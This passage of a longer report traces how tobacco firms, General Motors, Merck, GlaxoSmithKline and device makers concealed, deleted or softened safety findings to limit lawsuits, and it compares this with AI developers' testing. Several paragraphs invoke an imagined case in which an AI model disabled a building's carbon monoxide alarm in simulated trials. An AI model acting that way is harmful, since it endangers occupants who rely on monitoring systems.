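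Device makers must report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which normally puts the reports in a searchable public database. In the 1990s thousands arrived every month, and about 15 employees had to review them. To save work, the FDA let makers of certain devices send quarterly summaries instead. The programme ran from 1999 to 2019 and grew from 12 categories of device to 102. It collected 5.8 million reports, compared with 8.2 million in the public database over the same period. The FDA said it didn't publish the summaries because their format didn't fit the database. Few people outside the agency knew they existed until Kaiser Health News reported on them in March 2019, and the FDA ended the programme that June.

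The arrangement made it possible to compare devices with equally bad records when the public saw only part of one device's record. Galasso and Luo found that the number of public reports predicted whether a company would face mass litigation over a device. Among devices with the same number of public reports, extra hidden ones made no difference. Their estimates imply that doubling the public reports, with the total unchanged, was associated with a rise of about 0.4 percentage points in the chance of active litigation in a given year. That is a large increase, since the average chance across all devices and years was also about 0.4%.

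About 39% of the hidden reports involved an injury or death, a slightly higher share than in the public database. The result also held when Galasso and Luo left out the 12 original categories, whose problems lawyers might have known about anyway. But the programme covered an unusually large share of the riskiest devices, so *Riegel v. Medtronic* may explain some of the missing litigation.

Federal law generally bars plaintiffs from using a manufacturer's mandatory reports as evidence, so the public reports probably led to suits in other ways. Defence lawyers say that plaintiffs' firms search the database for patterns of injury and then advertise for clients. Keeping safety research out of court may therefore not be enough to encourage candour. Even if no jury could see an AI developer's published test results, lawyers could use them to decide which behaviour to investigate and then look for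 people it had harmed.

The companies already had the information in the hidden reports, so the study provides no direct evidence on whether they investigate less when they must publish. It shows why a company might want to keep what it knows private, and Galasso and Luo ask whether publication makes companies and doctors less willing to report problems. European regulators collect similar reports and refuse to publish them. But hiding reports also deprives patients and doctors of information. For almost twenty years, an American surgeon who looked up one of these devices in the public database could have missed thousands of reported failures.

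## Tobacco and after: how companies control the written record

A company that has studied a danger can keep the results out of court by controlling what its staff write, who holds the documents and when it deletes them. Cigarette makers did all of this for decades, and other industries use milder versions today. Most of these methods are lawful if a company adopts them early enough and for an ordinary business reason, so rulings against companies usually depend on when and why they adopted them.

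### Research under lawyers' control

The heads of the largest American cigarette companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, their public relations adviser, John Hill, convinced them that funding research that sowed doubt would serve them better than shunning science. A board of scientists chose most of the committee's grants, but the companies' lawyers chose others, called "special projects", with future lawsuits in mind.

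Lawyers also influenced research inside the companies. At Philip Morris in the early 1980s, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele found that rats would repeatedly press a lever for nicotine, which suggested it was addictive. The company made them withdraw a paper that a journal had already accepted. In 1984, while defending a suit over a smoker's lung cancer, the company closed their laboratory.

When a company's lawyers commission research to prepare for a case, American courts normally protect the results as work product, meaning material that a party or its consultants create because of litigation. The protection doesn't cover research that the company would have done anyway. If a company hides such research behind a false claim of privilege, a judge can order it to produce the documents and pay the other side's costs. Hiding the research isn't spoliation, because the documents still exist. The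 crime-fraud exception applies to work product too.

Judges were slow to apply that exception to tobacco. In 1992 a federal judge in New Jersey, H. Lee Sarokin, ordered the companies to produce documents about special projects. An appeals court threw out the order and took Sarokin off the case, because his opinion's harsh language made him look biased. Six years later a state judge in Minnesota ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 documents they had withheld as privileged, and the Supreme Court refused to intervene.

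### Results kept abroad

Brown & Williamson, a cigarette company in Kentucky, belonged to British American Tobacco (BAT), which did much of its biological research in Europe. In January 1985 a company lawyer, J. Kendrick Wells, wrote a memo about removing "deadwood" from the research department's files, including reports on BAT's experiments with mice. Wells suggested boxing up the papers, perhaps to ship them to BAT in England, and telling the staff not to "make any notes, memos or lists". In 1970, the head of research at Philip Morris recommended buying a laboratory in Cologne, partly because the company could do things there that it was reluctant to do in the United States.

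A company may lawfully do its research abroad, but this protects its documents from American lawsuits less than one might expect. American discovery covers documents in a party's "possession, custody, or control", wherever they are kept, so a parent company usually has to produce what its foreign subsidiary holds. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that American judges may order a company to produce documents even when foreign secrecy laws forbid it. The Wells memo's plan to send documents up to a foreign parent was cleverer, because an American subsidiary often can't make its parent send them back. The plaintiff then has to persuade an American court that it has authority over the parent too. Sending documents away to hide them from an expected lawsuit is misconduct, but a plaintiff who doesn't know the documents exist can't complain about it.

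### Deletion schedules

Every large organisation has to delete records, because storage costs money, privacy laws can require deletion, and useful records are hard to find among twenty years of drafts. These reasons make a retention policy lawful even if its managers are also glad that plaintiffs will find less.

The Supreme Court said much the same in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005). In October 2001, as regulators began to examine the accounts of the energy company Enron, a lawyer at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, reminded the audit team about the firm's document retention policy. Staff then shredded documents until a subpoena arrived in November. A jury convicted the firm of corruptly persuading its employees to withhold documents from an official proceeding. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding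 that the firm knew it was doing wrong or had a particular proceeding in mind. The Court added that managers may ordinarily tell staff to follow a valid retention policy. By then Andersen had lost its licences and nearly all of its 28,000 American employees. Congress had closed much of this gap in the law in 2002 by making it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun.

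Since December 2015, federal judges in civil cases have applied the current version of Rule 37(e) to lost electronic records. The rule applies if the company should have kept a record because it expected or faced a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the other side can't get the information elsewhere. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order a remedy to repair the harm, such as letting its lawyers tell the jury about the deletion. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were damaging to the company, or decide the whole case against it, only after finding that it intended to deprive the other side of the information, and gross carelessness isn't enough. The rule doesn't cover paper records, and some federal courts punish their careless loss more severely.

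A company that sets its deletion schedule well before any lawsuit is therefore fairly safe. In the imagined case of the model that disabled a carbon monoxide alarm, the researcher wrote the two-page report four months before release. If the developer had deleted all such reports after 90 days, this one would have been gone a month before release. The developer would probably have broken no rule, and the engineers working on the next model would have lost the report too.

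The law is less clear about companies that can always expect another lawsuit. Rolah McCabe, an Australian who had started smoking at 12, sued BAT's Australian company in 2001, when she was 51 and dying of lung cancer. Her lawyers received 844 documents from the company, 788 of them advertisements. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the lawyers for an earlier plaintiff, Mrs Cremona, had 11,600. After the Cremona case ended in 1998, the company destroyed thousands of documents under its retention policy, including a CD-ROM with images of 30,000 documents.

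In March 2002 Justice Geoffrey Eames of the Supreme Court of Victoria found that the policy's main purpose was to destroy damaging documents under cover of "house-keeping". He concluded that the company and its solicitors, Clayton Utz, had set out to deny McCabe a fair trial, and he struck out the company's defence. A court then awarded her A$700,000. She had given up her claim to punitive damages to get a decision while she was alive, and she died that October.

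The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in December 2002 (summarised in Tobacco Control Laws' *British American Tobacco Australia Services Ltd v. Cowell*, 2002). The judges agreed that the company had failed to meet its discovery obligations but did not think this justified striking out its defence. They held that a court should step in over documents destroyed before a case begins only if the destruction was an attempt to pervert the course of justice or a contempt of court. They also cleared the solicitors of devising the strategy. Image & Data Manager's *BAT wins appeal and right to re-trial* quotes Clayton Utz as saying that it had only reviewed the policy and advised on its legal consequences.

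The appeal court's test was much harder for a plaintiff to meet than the American one, under which the duty to keep documents begins once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit. Rambus, an American chip designer, destroyed documents on a "shred day" in August 1999 while preparing to sue other companies over its patents. An appeals court agreed in 2011 that this was spoliation because the lawsuits were already foreseeable. Victoria's parliament responded to McCabe's case in 2006 by making it a crime to destroy documents that are reasonably likely to be needed as evidence in future proceedings.

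Even a direct order to keep records may not work. In 1999 Judge Gladys Kessler ordered Philip Morris to preserve documents for a federal lawsuit, but for at least two years the company kept deleting emails more than 60 days old every month. According to the Department of Justice's history of the case, Kessler found eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" at fault. She barred them from testifying and fined the company and its parent, Altria, $2.75 million, which was less than half an hour's revenue for Altria. The government also wanted her to presume specific facts against the company, such as that it had marketed cigarettes to children. Kessler refused because nobody could know what the deleted emails had said. This is a general weakness of the law on spoliation, or destruction of evidence, because a company that destroys records thoroughly also destroys the evidence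 of how much they mattered.

### How the tobacco documents came out

The first large release was a leak by Merrell Williams, a paralegal who sorted Brown & Williamson's documents for its lawyers and secretly copied thousands of pages. In 1994 a set reached Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who gave it to the university library. The company sued to get the papers back and lost, as *The move to open* recounts, and the university put them online in 1995.

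In a 1963 memo, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." The company considered sharing its nicotine research with the Surgeon General, whose committee was preparing a report on smoking, but decided not to. The 1964 report called smoking a habit rather than an addiction. The Surgeon General's office did not call nicotine addictive until 1988, and the public did not see Yeaman's memo until 1994.

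Minnesota obtained far more through a lawsuit that it and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield filed against the cigarette companies in August 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. Their lawyers won access to the indexes that the companies' own lawyers had made of their files, so they did not have to guess which documents to ask for. The companies settled in May 1998, near the end of the trial, for more than $6 billion. They also had to open millions of pages to the public in Minnesota and, for BAT's papers, in Guildford, England. Later that year, the companies' settlement with 46 other states required them to put their documents online and keep adding to them until 2010, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*.

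The federal lawsuit ended in August 2006 with an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. Kessler held that the largest companies had violated the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress passed to fight organised crime, but that the smallest defendant, Liggett, was not liable. Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) reproduces her finding that, over about fifty years, various companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents, partly to protect themselves from smokers' lawsuits and partly to avoid regulation. Kessler also wrote at length about the companies' lawyers, who in her account had told scientists what to study and what to avoid.

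The companies paid no damages. The government had wanted them to give up $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the Act didn't allow this. Kessler instead ordered them to publish corrections and to keep their litigation documents public for another 15 years. After appeals and arguments over wording, the corrections began to appear in newspapers and on television in November 2017.

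By early 2008 the public could read more than 47 million pages of industry documents. Researchers used them to show that the companies' programmes to discourage young people from smoking were meant to head off regulation. *The "Ultimate Prize" for Big Tobacco* describes how two researchers, Lee and Collin, compared BAT's internal sales figures for China with official import figures and found signs of large-scale smuggling, which few other sources could have revealed. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* reconstructed the history of two industry bodies from about 1,000 of the documents, but warns that its account is probably conservative because the companies had destroyed so many others.

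Concealment helped protect American cigarette companies from lawsuits for about forty years. Smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims against them between 1954 and 1994, and the companies paid nothing on any of them. They won partly because they also outspent their opponents and persuaded juries that smokers had known the risks. Warnings about lung cancer were public throughout this period. The secrets were mainly about nicotine and how much the companies knew, the kind of evidence that leads juries to award punitive damages.

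Some secrecy continued after exposure. Braznell, Laurence and colleagues (2024), in *Keep it a secret*, studied 24 leaked documents from Philip Morris International and its Japanese affiliate, dated 2012 to 2020. The documents suggest that the affiliate paid for a Japanese university study through another company to hide its involvement.

### Chats that delete themselves

Messaging software can now automatically delete messages, as Philip Morris's email system did every month. Companies may lawfully use self-deleting messages until a litigation hold applies, when they must turn the deletion off. In 2020 a federal judge in California ruled against a self-driving car company in a trade-secrets case without a trial, partly because its staff had moved to a self-deleting messaging app after a court order to preserve evidence.

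The best-known rulings concern Google. From 2008 its internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee chose to save them. When Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over its app store in 2020, Google told several hundred employees to preserve relevant messages but let each of them decide which chats were relevant, though it could have turned off the deletion centrally. In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep evidence from the other side. He later told the jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google. They ruled against the company that December, though they had plenty of other evidence.

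Two more federal judges criticised the practice without punishing it. Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised internet search, wrote that a company that leaves preservation to its employees "does so at its own peril". Leonie Brinkema, who ruled against Google over advertising technology in April 2025, said that its conduct might well deserve sanctions. Both judges thought the surviving evidence was enough to decide the case, so neither needed to presume what the lost chats contained. But plaintiffs need that presumption most when little evidence survives, and such a case may end before a judge can consider making it.

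These were competition cases, and nobody has shown that Google hid a danger to anyone by deleting chats. But the cases show that even a very large company facing many lawsuits can delete messages it should have kept.

### Rules about which words to use

Companies have no need to delete damaging documents if employees never write them, and in-house lawyers openly teach employees to avoid writing them. The Association of Corporate Counsel published a 2023 guide to this by Katie Maechler, Stephanie Laws and Abigail Maier. *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell* recommends that writers who go beyond what they know make clear that they are giving an opinion, and it warns that a phrase like "this is negligence" can become "a smoking gun for the other side".

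The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice filed in a dispute over what Meta's lawyers said about its research, quotes the guide as an example of routine legal advice. The two business groups argue that in court one employee's guess can look like the company's conclusion, and that companies will stop consulting lawyers if judges treat such advice as misconduct. Weil (2012), a law firm that defends companies, recommended a company-wide "document discipline" programme and said the aim was not to cover anything up.

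Courts largely accept this view. According to SDNY Blog, which covers the federal court in Manhattan, Judge Castel ruled that lawyers may review draft business documents before they circulate, and that doing so is "prudent". Telling staff how to write isn't spoliation, because no evidence has been lost.

General Motors gave its employees this kind of advice in a 2008 presentation on writing about possible safety problems. The presentation listed 68 words to avoid, by the Associated Press's count. CNN (2014) reported that the list included "Hindenburg", "rolling sarcophagus" and "You're toast", but also "safety", "serious", "failure" and "defect". Employees were to write "issue, condition, matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

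Some of the presentation's advice was good. It discouraged comments such as "Unbelievable engineering screw-up" and offered as a model a description of windscreen wipers that ran for a few seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes, which is much more useful to an engineer. But its replacement for "defect", "does not perform to design", could describe a loose door handle or a failed brake. According to Associated Press' *GM recall investigation reveals banned words*, the presentation advised against "defect" because people could regard the word as a legal admission. The word also has consequences under federal law, because a carmaker must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect.

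The presentation became public in May 2014, after GM recalled about 2.2 million cars in the United States. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and similar models turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a driver's knee could switch off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. GM linked the fault to 13 deaths at the time, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. Friedman (2014), then head of NHTSA, said in *GM Consent Order Press Conference* that the company had discouraged words that engineers need to report suspected dangers to their superiors.

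GM hired a former federal prosecutor, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken more than ten years. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) told the Senate that his team had interviewed over 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. In 2004 and 2005, GM's engineers knew that the cars stalled but did not know that a stall disabled the airbags, so they treated stalling as an inconvenience and debated whether a repair was worth the money. In 2006 one engineer approved a stronger switch without changing its part number, which confused those who later tried to work out why the older cars were more dangerous.

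The list of words can't have caused the first mistake, because the engineers misjudged the stalls at least three years before the presentation. The inquiry found a more harmful habit of taking no notes at important safety meetings, because employees believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. Nobody could name a lawyer who had said so, and Valukas's team found no written instruction, but staff had passed the rule on for years. As a result, many committees had no clear record of who had attended or what they had decided. Vlasic reports in *GM lawyers hid fatal flaw, from critics and one another* that a Wisconsin police trooper's findings, which identified the faulty switch, sat unread in the legal department's files from 2007 until 2014.

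A lawsuit helped expose the fault. The family of a woman who died in a Cobalt hired an engineer, who took two ignition switches apart and found that GM had changed the design. GM's own investigators had not done this in years of studying the crashes. The company settled with the family for $5 million, the most its lawyers could offer without asking the general counsel. It was their fifth settlement over a death linked to the switch, but the general counsel learned of the deaths only in February 2014. GM took another ten months after the family's discovery to recall the cars.

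In the litigation that followed, much of the lawyers' role stayed private. Judge Jesse Furman refused to apply the crime-fraud exception to the internal correspondence of King & Spalding, GM's outside law firm, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the lawyers wrote it to further a crime or fraud. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, GM agreed to pay $35 million, then the maximum penalty, and to train its staff to discuss defects and their consequences. The training had to disavow the parts of the old presentation that played down safety. Most of GM's obligations under the order lasted three years, but the training requirement has no end date.

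### Investigators who don't write reports

Evidence from computer security shows more directly how fear of discovery affects what people learn. After a data breach, a company often asks a law firm to hire the technical investigators so that it can claim their work is privileged. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, about this arrangement.

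Court rulings had made the lawyers cautious. After hackers stole data on about 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank's law firm commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing. Capital One had already been paying Mandiant for similar work and would have needed such a report even without a lawsuit. It had also shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant. Lawyers could reasonably conclude that a report was harder to protect if it was useful to the business and widely read.

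The interviews suggest that many lawyers drew this lesson. They often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited direct contact between investigators and the company's staff, and let few employees see the conclusions. Some preferred investigators who had never worked for the company, because a court would be less likely to treat their report as ordinary business. But these investigators also knew less about the company's network. Lawyers frequently refused to give anything written to insurers, regulators or the police. They increasingly told investigators not to write a final report.

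Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that these habits make it harder for companies to learn from breaches, and harder for insurers to find out which defences work. They propose protecting this material whether or not a lawyer is involved, and in return requiring companies to disclose specific evidence about each breach. The study relies on what people in the industry said about their work, and it didn't measure whether companies with missing reports suffered more breaches later. Investigators may also have reason to resent the lawyers who direct them. But lawyers were among the people interviewed, and companies would normally keep these practices quiet. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a related study involving some of the same researchers, drew on 69 interviews, data on commercial relationships and an online workshop to check its findings.

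When staff avoid writing a fact down, their colleagues lose the information too, a problem that affected the breach investigators and GM's engineers but mostly not the tobacco scientists. A spoken warning reaches only the people in the room, and some of them will have left the company by the time it matters. Cigarette companies hid their research from the public, but the scientists who did it knew what they had found, and many of the documents survived for plaintiffs and historians to read.

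Vague wording can do the same damage even when the document is kept. If the researcher in the imagined case had followed GM's list and written that the model "does not perform to design" in a small number of simulated trials, the sentence would have been of little use to a lawyer. But an engineer connecting the model to a building's controls would not have learned that it had disabled a monitoring system, and so would have had no particular reason to keep the model away from the alarm.

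## Drug companies: unpublished trials and what forced them out

A drug company can't avoid a bad result by refusing to test, because the FDA requires clinical trials before it approves a new drug. The company must submit the results of its failed trials as well as its successful ones. Until 2007, however, no federal law required it to show those results to doctors or patients. The FDA and the medical journals therefore built up separate records of each drug, and researchers could find what was missing from the journals by comparing the two.

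### The missing antidepressant trials

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about the same trials. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, made them look positive, and only three were reported as negative or questionable.

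The journal articles made it appear that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. They also made the drugs look 32% more effective on average than the full data did, and 69% more effective in the worst case. The drugs still beat a placebo in the FDA's data, but by a smaller margin.

A failed trial can look like a success because researchers measure many things. The trial's plan names in advance the one measurement that will decide the result. If the drug does no better than placebo on that one, the article can lead with another on which the drug did better. If a useless drug is tested on ten unrelated measurements, there is about a 22% chance, by the usual statistical standard, that it will appear to beat placebo on at least one by luck.

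Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit their bad results or the journals had rejected them. Scientists in general prefer to publish successes, a tendency that one of Turner's colleagues, Robert Rosenthal, had named the "file drawer problem" in 1979 (Sparks 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*). Some of the companies responded that they posted results on their own websites or in public registers, according to Medical News Today. By 2008 that was partly true, though GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of Paxil, had opened its register only after a state sued it.

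### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 as easier on the stomach than older painkillers. The first warning came in 2000 from a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, in which 20 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck said the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The article on the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* left out three of the 20 heart attacks, although Merck had reported them to the FDA. The journal's editors learned through later litigation that some of the authors had known about the three well before publication. Merck said those three heart attacks had happened after the planned cut-off date for counting.

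The second warning stayed inside the company for longer. Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. On 8 April 2001 one of its statisticians combined the deaths in two of those trials and found 34 among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on placebo, roughly three times the risk. In July Merck gave the FDA a different count, 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo, and said that the deaths showed no specific increase in risk.

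Both counts came from the same trials. The statistician had counted patients in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they were still taking the pills. In the larger trial, the July count apparently left out anyone who had stopped more than two weeks before dying. People who feel ill often stop taking a drug, so a count limited to current users can leave out patients it has harmed.

When the FDA asked in December 2001 whether it was ethical to continue the larger trial, Merck called the differences small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". The trial had no independent safety board, and it ran for almost two more years, during which 20 more patients died on Vioxx and 12 on placebo. The FDA received the full death counts in 2003, without detailed analysis. The journal articles on the two trials, published in 2004 and 2005, described the drug as well tolerated. The 2005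 article gave the deaths in its text, but split them into two groups that add up to 41 on Vioxx and 20 on placebo, and it included no statistical test of the difference.

All this became public because Richard Kronmal, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, had worked for a plaintiff's lawyer and could analyse Merck's files. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) compared the internal analysis with what the company had told the FDA and the journals. Researchers who had also been consultants for plaintiffs used about 250 court documents to study who wrote the articles on Vioxx. They found that Merck's staff or hired writers had drafted many of them and then recruited academics as authors. Only half of 72 review articles disclosed Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author. Merck denied wrongdoing, according to Our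 Bodies Ourselves' *More Controversy Surrounding Merck and Vioxx*. The researchers' work for plaintiffs is a reason for caution about which documents they chose, but less so about the death figures, which come from Merck's own data.

Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004 because of a third clinical trial, not because of lawsuits. The trial tested whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel, and it showed about twice as many heart attacks and strokes on Vioxx as on placebo. Tens of thousands of people then sued. In August 2005 a Texas jury awarded one widow $253 million, mostly in punitive damages, though a state cap would have cut that by about nine-tenths and an appeals court later threw out the verdict. Merck won most of the cases that went to trial. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 suits, without admitting fault.

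The settlement was roughly two years' sales of Vioxx. David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If he was right, Merck paid between $35,000 and $55,000 for each case, many of them fatal. On those figures L, the share of the harm that a company pays for in the formula for the best release date, was low even in one of the largest drug settlements in history.

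### Paxil and Study 329

Starting in 1994, the company that became GlaxoSmithKline tested its antidepressant Paxil on 275 teenagers in a trial called Study 329. Paxil did no better than a placebo on the main measures in the trial's plan. Stating that the drug had not been shown to work would be "commercially unacceptable", according to an internal company paper from 1998. A 2001 journal article on the trial described Paxil as "generally well tolerated and effective" for depressed adolescents.

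British regulators reviewed the company's data and in June 2003 advised doctors not to give Paxil to depressed patients under 18. The internal paper leaked, and the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* reported on it in early 2004. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud, alleging that it had run at least five trials of Paxil in young people and published only Study 329.

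New York claimed that GlaxoSmithKline had misled doctors about Paxil, so unlike the Vioxx plaintiffs, it did not have to prove that the drug had injured anyone. The case ended after twelve weeks, in August 2004, when the company paid $2.5 million, admitted nothing and agreed to post summaries of its trial results online. According to the complaint, Paxil prescriptions for young people's mood disorders had brought in about $55 million in 2002, so the payment equaled less than three weeks of that revenue.

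The obligation to post results mattered much more, at least to researchers. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, a 2008 analysis of six antidepressants, used data the FDA had released under the Freedom of Information Act. The release lacked the key figures for nine trials in which the drug had failed to beat placebo. The researchers found the figures for four of these trials in GlaxoSmithKline's online register, so in that instance the company had told the public more about its failed trials than the FDA had.

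The fullest account of Study 329 did not appear until 2015, when a team led by Joanna Le Noury obtained the trial's underlying records, including about 77,000 pages of patients' forms, and published a reanalysis in the *BMJ*. It found that Paxil was no more effective than placebo. It also found that 11 of the 93 teenagers on the drug had suicidal or self-harming episodes, where the 2001 article had reported 5. Part of the difference came from labels. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes how researchers in antidepressant trials recorded suicidal thoughts and even attempts as "emotional lability" or as treatment failures. Like "does not perform to design" at General Motors, these labels kept the events on record but hid them from anyone who didn't open the individual files.

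### Registration, and how well companies obey

In September 2004, a few weeks after the Paxil settlement, the editors of the leading medical journals announced they would publish a trial only if its sponsor had publicly registered it before it began. A company could still leave a failed trial unpublished, but outsiders would know it existed. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005.

In 2007 Congress made registration and reporting a legal duty for most trials of drugs and devices beyond the earliest stage. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* summarises the terms. The sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and post summary results within 12 months of collecting the last of its main data. Since January 2017, sponsors have also had to post results for products that the FDA has not approved, including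 many that failed. Sponsors who don't comply risk fines of more than $10,000 a day.

Publication improved for newer drugs. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update of *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Seven of the 15 unsuccessful trials (47%) were published as unsuccessful, compared with 11% for the older drugs on a slightly revised count. In their list of trials, all 22 with a registration number were published in a journal, two of them in a misleading form, while six of the eight without a number were never published. They don't discuss this difference, and it doesn't prove that registration caused publication. Companies had to register trials they meant to publish, and the unregistered trials may have been older.

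The update suggests that the journals' rule and the 2007 law played a major part, but that publicity and lawsuits might have brought much of the improvement without them. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a study of diabetes drug trials, offers some evidence that the law helped. Sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials that the law covered (89%) but only 177 of the other 687 (26%). The two groups of trials also differed in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap.

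Compliance is still poor, though the duty to report results is nearly twenty years old. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the government's register. An earlier audit in *The Lancet* found that 36% of trials had gone unreported and only 41% had met the deadline, according to Clinical Trials Arena. The two sets of figures are hard to compare because the FDA didn't say which years its trials came from. Sponsors do better when the FDA has asked for a particular study. RAPS's *Study* (2026) reports that for nearly nine in ten drugs, companies completed the studies that the agency required or agreed with them at approval, and that they published the vast majority of the results.

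The FDA rarely punishes anyone for failing to report trial results. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. As of July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list showed no fine against any of the eight. Two small drug companies received formal notices in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The agency has also refused a petition to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

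### Sales, lawsuits or neglect

Fear of lawsuits may explain some of the unpublished trials, but companies also had a simpler reason to hide bad results: doctors don't prescribe drugs that don't work. Some researchers also never publish because nobody makes them. These three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Motive | What one would expect to find | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
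| Protecting sales | Failed trials disappear even when they hurt nobody; the company's papers mention the market | 33 of 36 unsuccessful antidepressant trials missing or presented as successes; the Paxil paper calls candour "commercially unacceptable"; Merck's marketing staff planned review articles |
| Fear of lawsuits | Evidence of harm disappears more than evidence of failure; lawyers take part in decisions | Merck understated deaths, and antidepressant trials mislabelled suicidal events; few published documents show lawyers deciding what to publish |
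| Neglect | Results go missing even where there is nothing to sell | Universities and hospitals post fewer results than companies do |

The antidepressant trials are the best evidence that companies withheld results to protect sales. A trial in which a drug does no better than a sugar pill is very bad for marketing, but it is a poor basis for an injury suit because the drug may not have hurt anyone. The Paxil paper states the commercial reason explicitly.

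Vioxx is harder to classify, because news of extra deaths both threatens sales and invites lawsuits. But a company that mainly feared lawsuits had a strong reason to disclose the deaths, since a proper warning is a good defence against claims by patients who take the drug afterwards. By understating the deaths, Merck protected its sales in 2001 and left itself more exposed to later claims. However, a warning would also have helped patients the drug had already injured to sue, and Merck may have weighed that too.

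Lawyers may have advised drug companies not to publish trials, even though no lawyers appear in the published documents. Attorney-client privilege would usually hide such advice, as it did for the cigarette makers until courts set the privilege aside.

Neglect probably explains more unpublished trials than either side of the argument about lawsuits would like. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that in France, sponsors had made results available within three years for 69% of private-sector trials completed in 2021 but only 21% of public ones. In Saudi Arabia the figures were 48% for industry and 4% for everyone else, according to *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia*. These recent figures come from a time when large companies employ people to meet reporting deadlines and many hospitals don't, so they are weak evidence of what motivated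 drug companies in the 1990s. But they show that an unpublished result is not, by itself, evidence of a guilty motive, and the same caution applies to an AI developer that publishes less than it used to.

### What the suits brought out, and what companies wrote

The two cases are good evidence that lawsuits can reveal facts that regulators, editors and readers missed. The FDA had seen a version of the data on the Alzheimer's deaths and asked the right question about them, but it didn't have the statistician's analysis. Getting that analysis to doctors took a lawsuit, a consultant with access to the files, and a journal willing to publish the consultant's findings.

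Disclosure also took seven years. Vioxx had been off the market for three and a half years when Psaty and Kronmal published in April 2008, so the Vioxx suits helped historians and editors more than patients. Within months, New York's suit over Paxil changed what the public could read, mainly because the state asked for publication instead of compensation. A private plaintiff with an injured child would have had to prove that the drug caused the injury, and would probably have settled with the documents still confidential.

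Neither case shows whether drug companies wrote less afterwards. They can cut only so much, because the FDA requires a written plan, a form for each patient and a full set of data. Opinions are easier to keep out of the record than data. A company that has trained its staff in document discipline could still produce every table in the Vioxx files while nobody wrote the memo that added up the deaths, or the paper that called honesty commercially unacceptable. Kronmal recalculated the deaths from the raw data, finding 57 against 29 once the trials were complete, and could have done so without the memo, but there would have been no proof that Merck knew.

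The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore had so much to find partly because a regulator had forced Merck to create it. No agency decides which tests a frontier AI developer must run before release or holds a complete set of the results. In the imagined case of the disabled alarm, the tenant's lawyers would find the 200 simulated trials only if the developer had chosen to run them and keep the report. Nobody could repeat Turner's comparison for AI models either, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tests they have run. Some proposals for registers of AI evaluations would fill that gap.

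## Social media: what happened to research used in court

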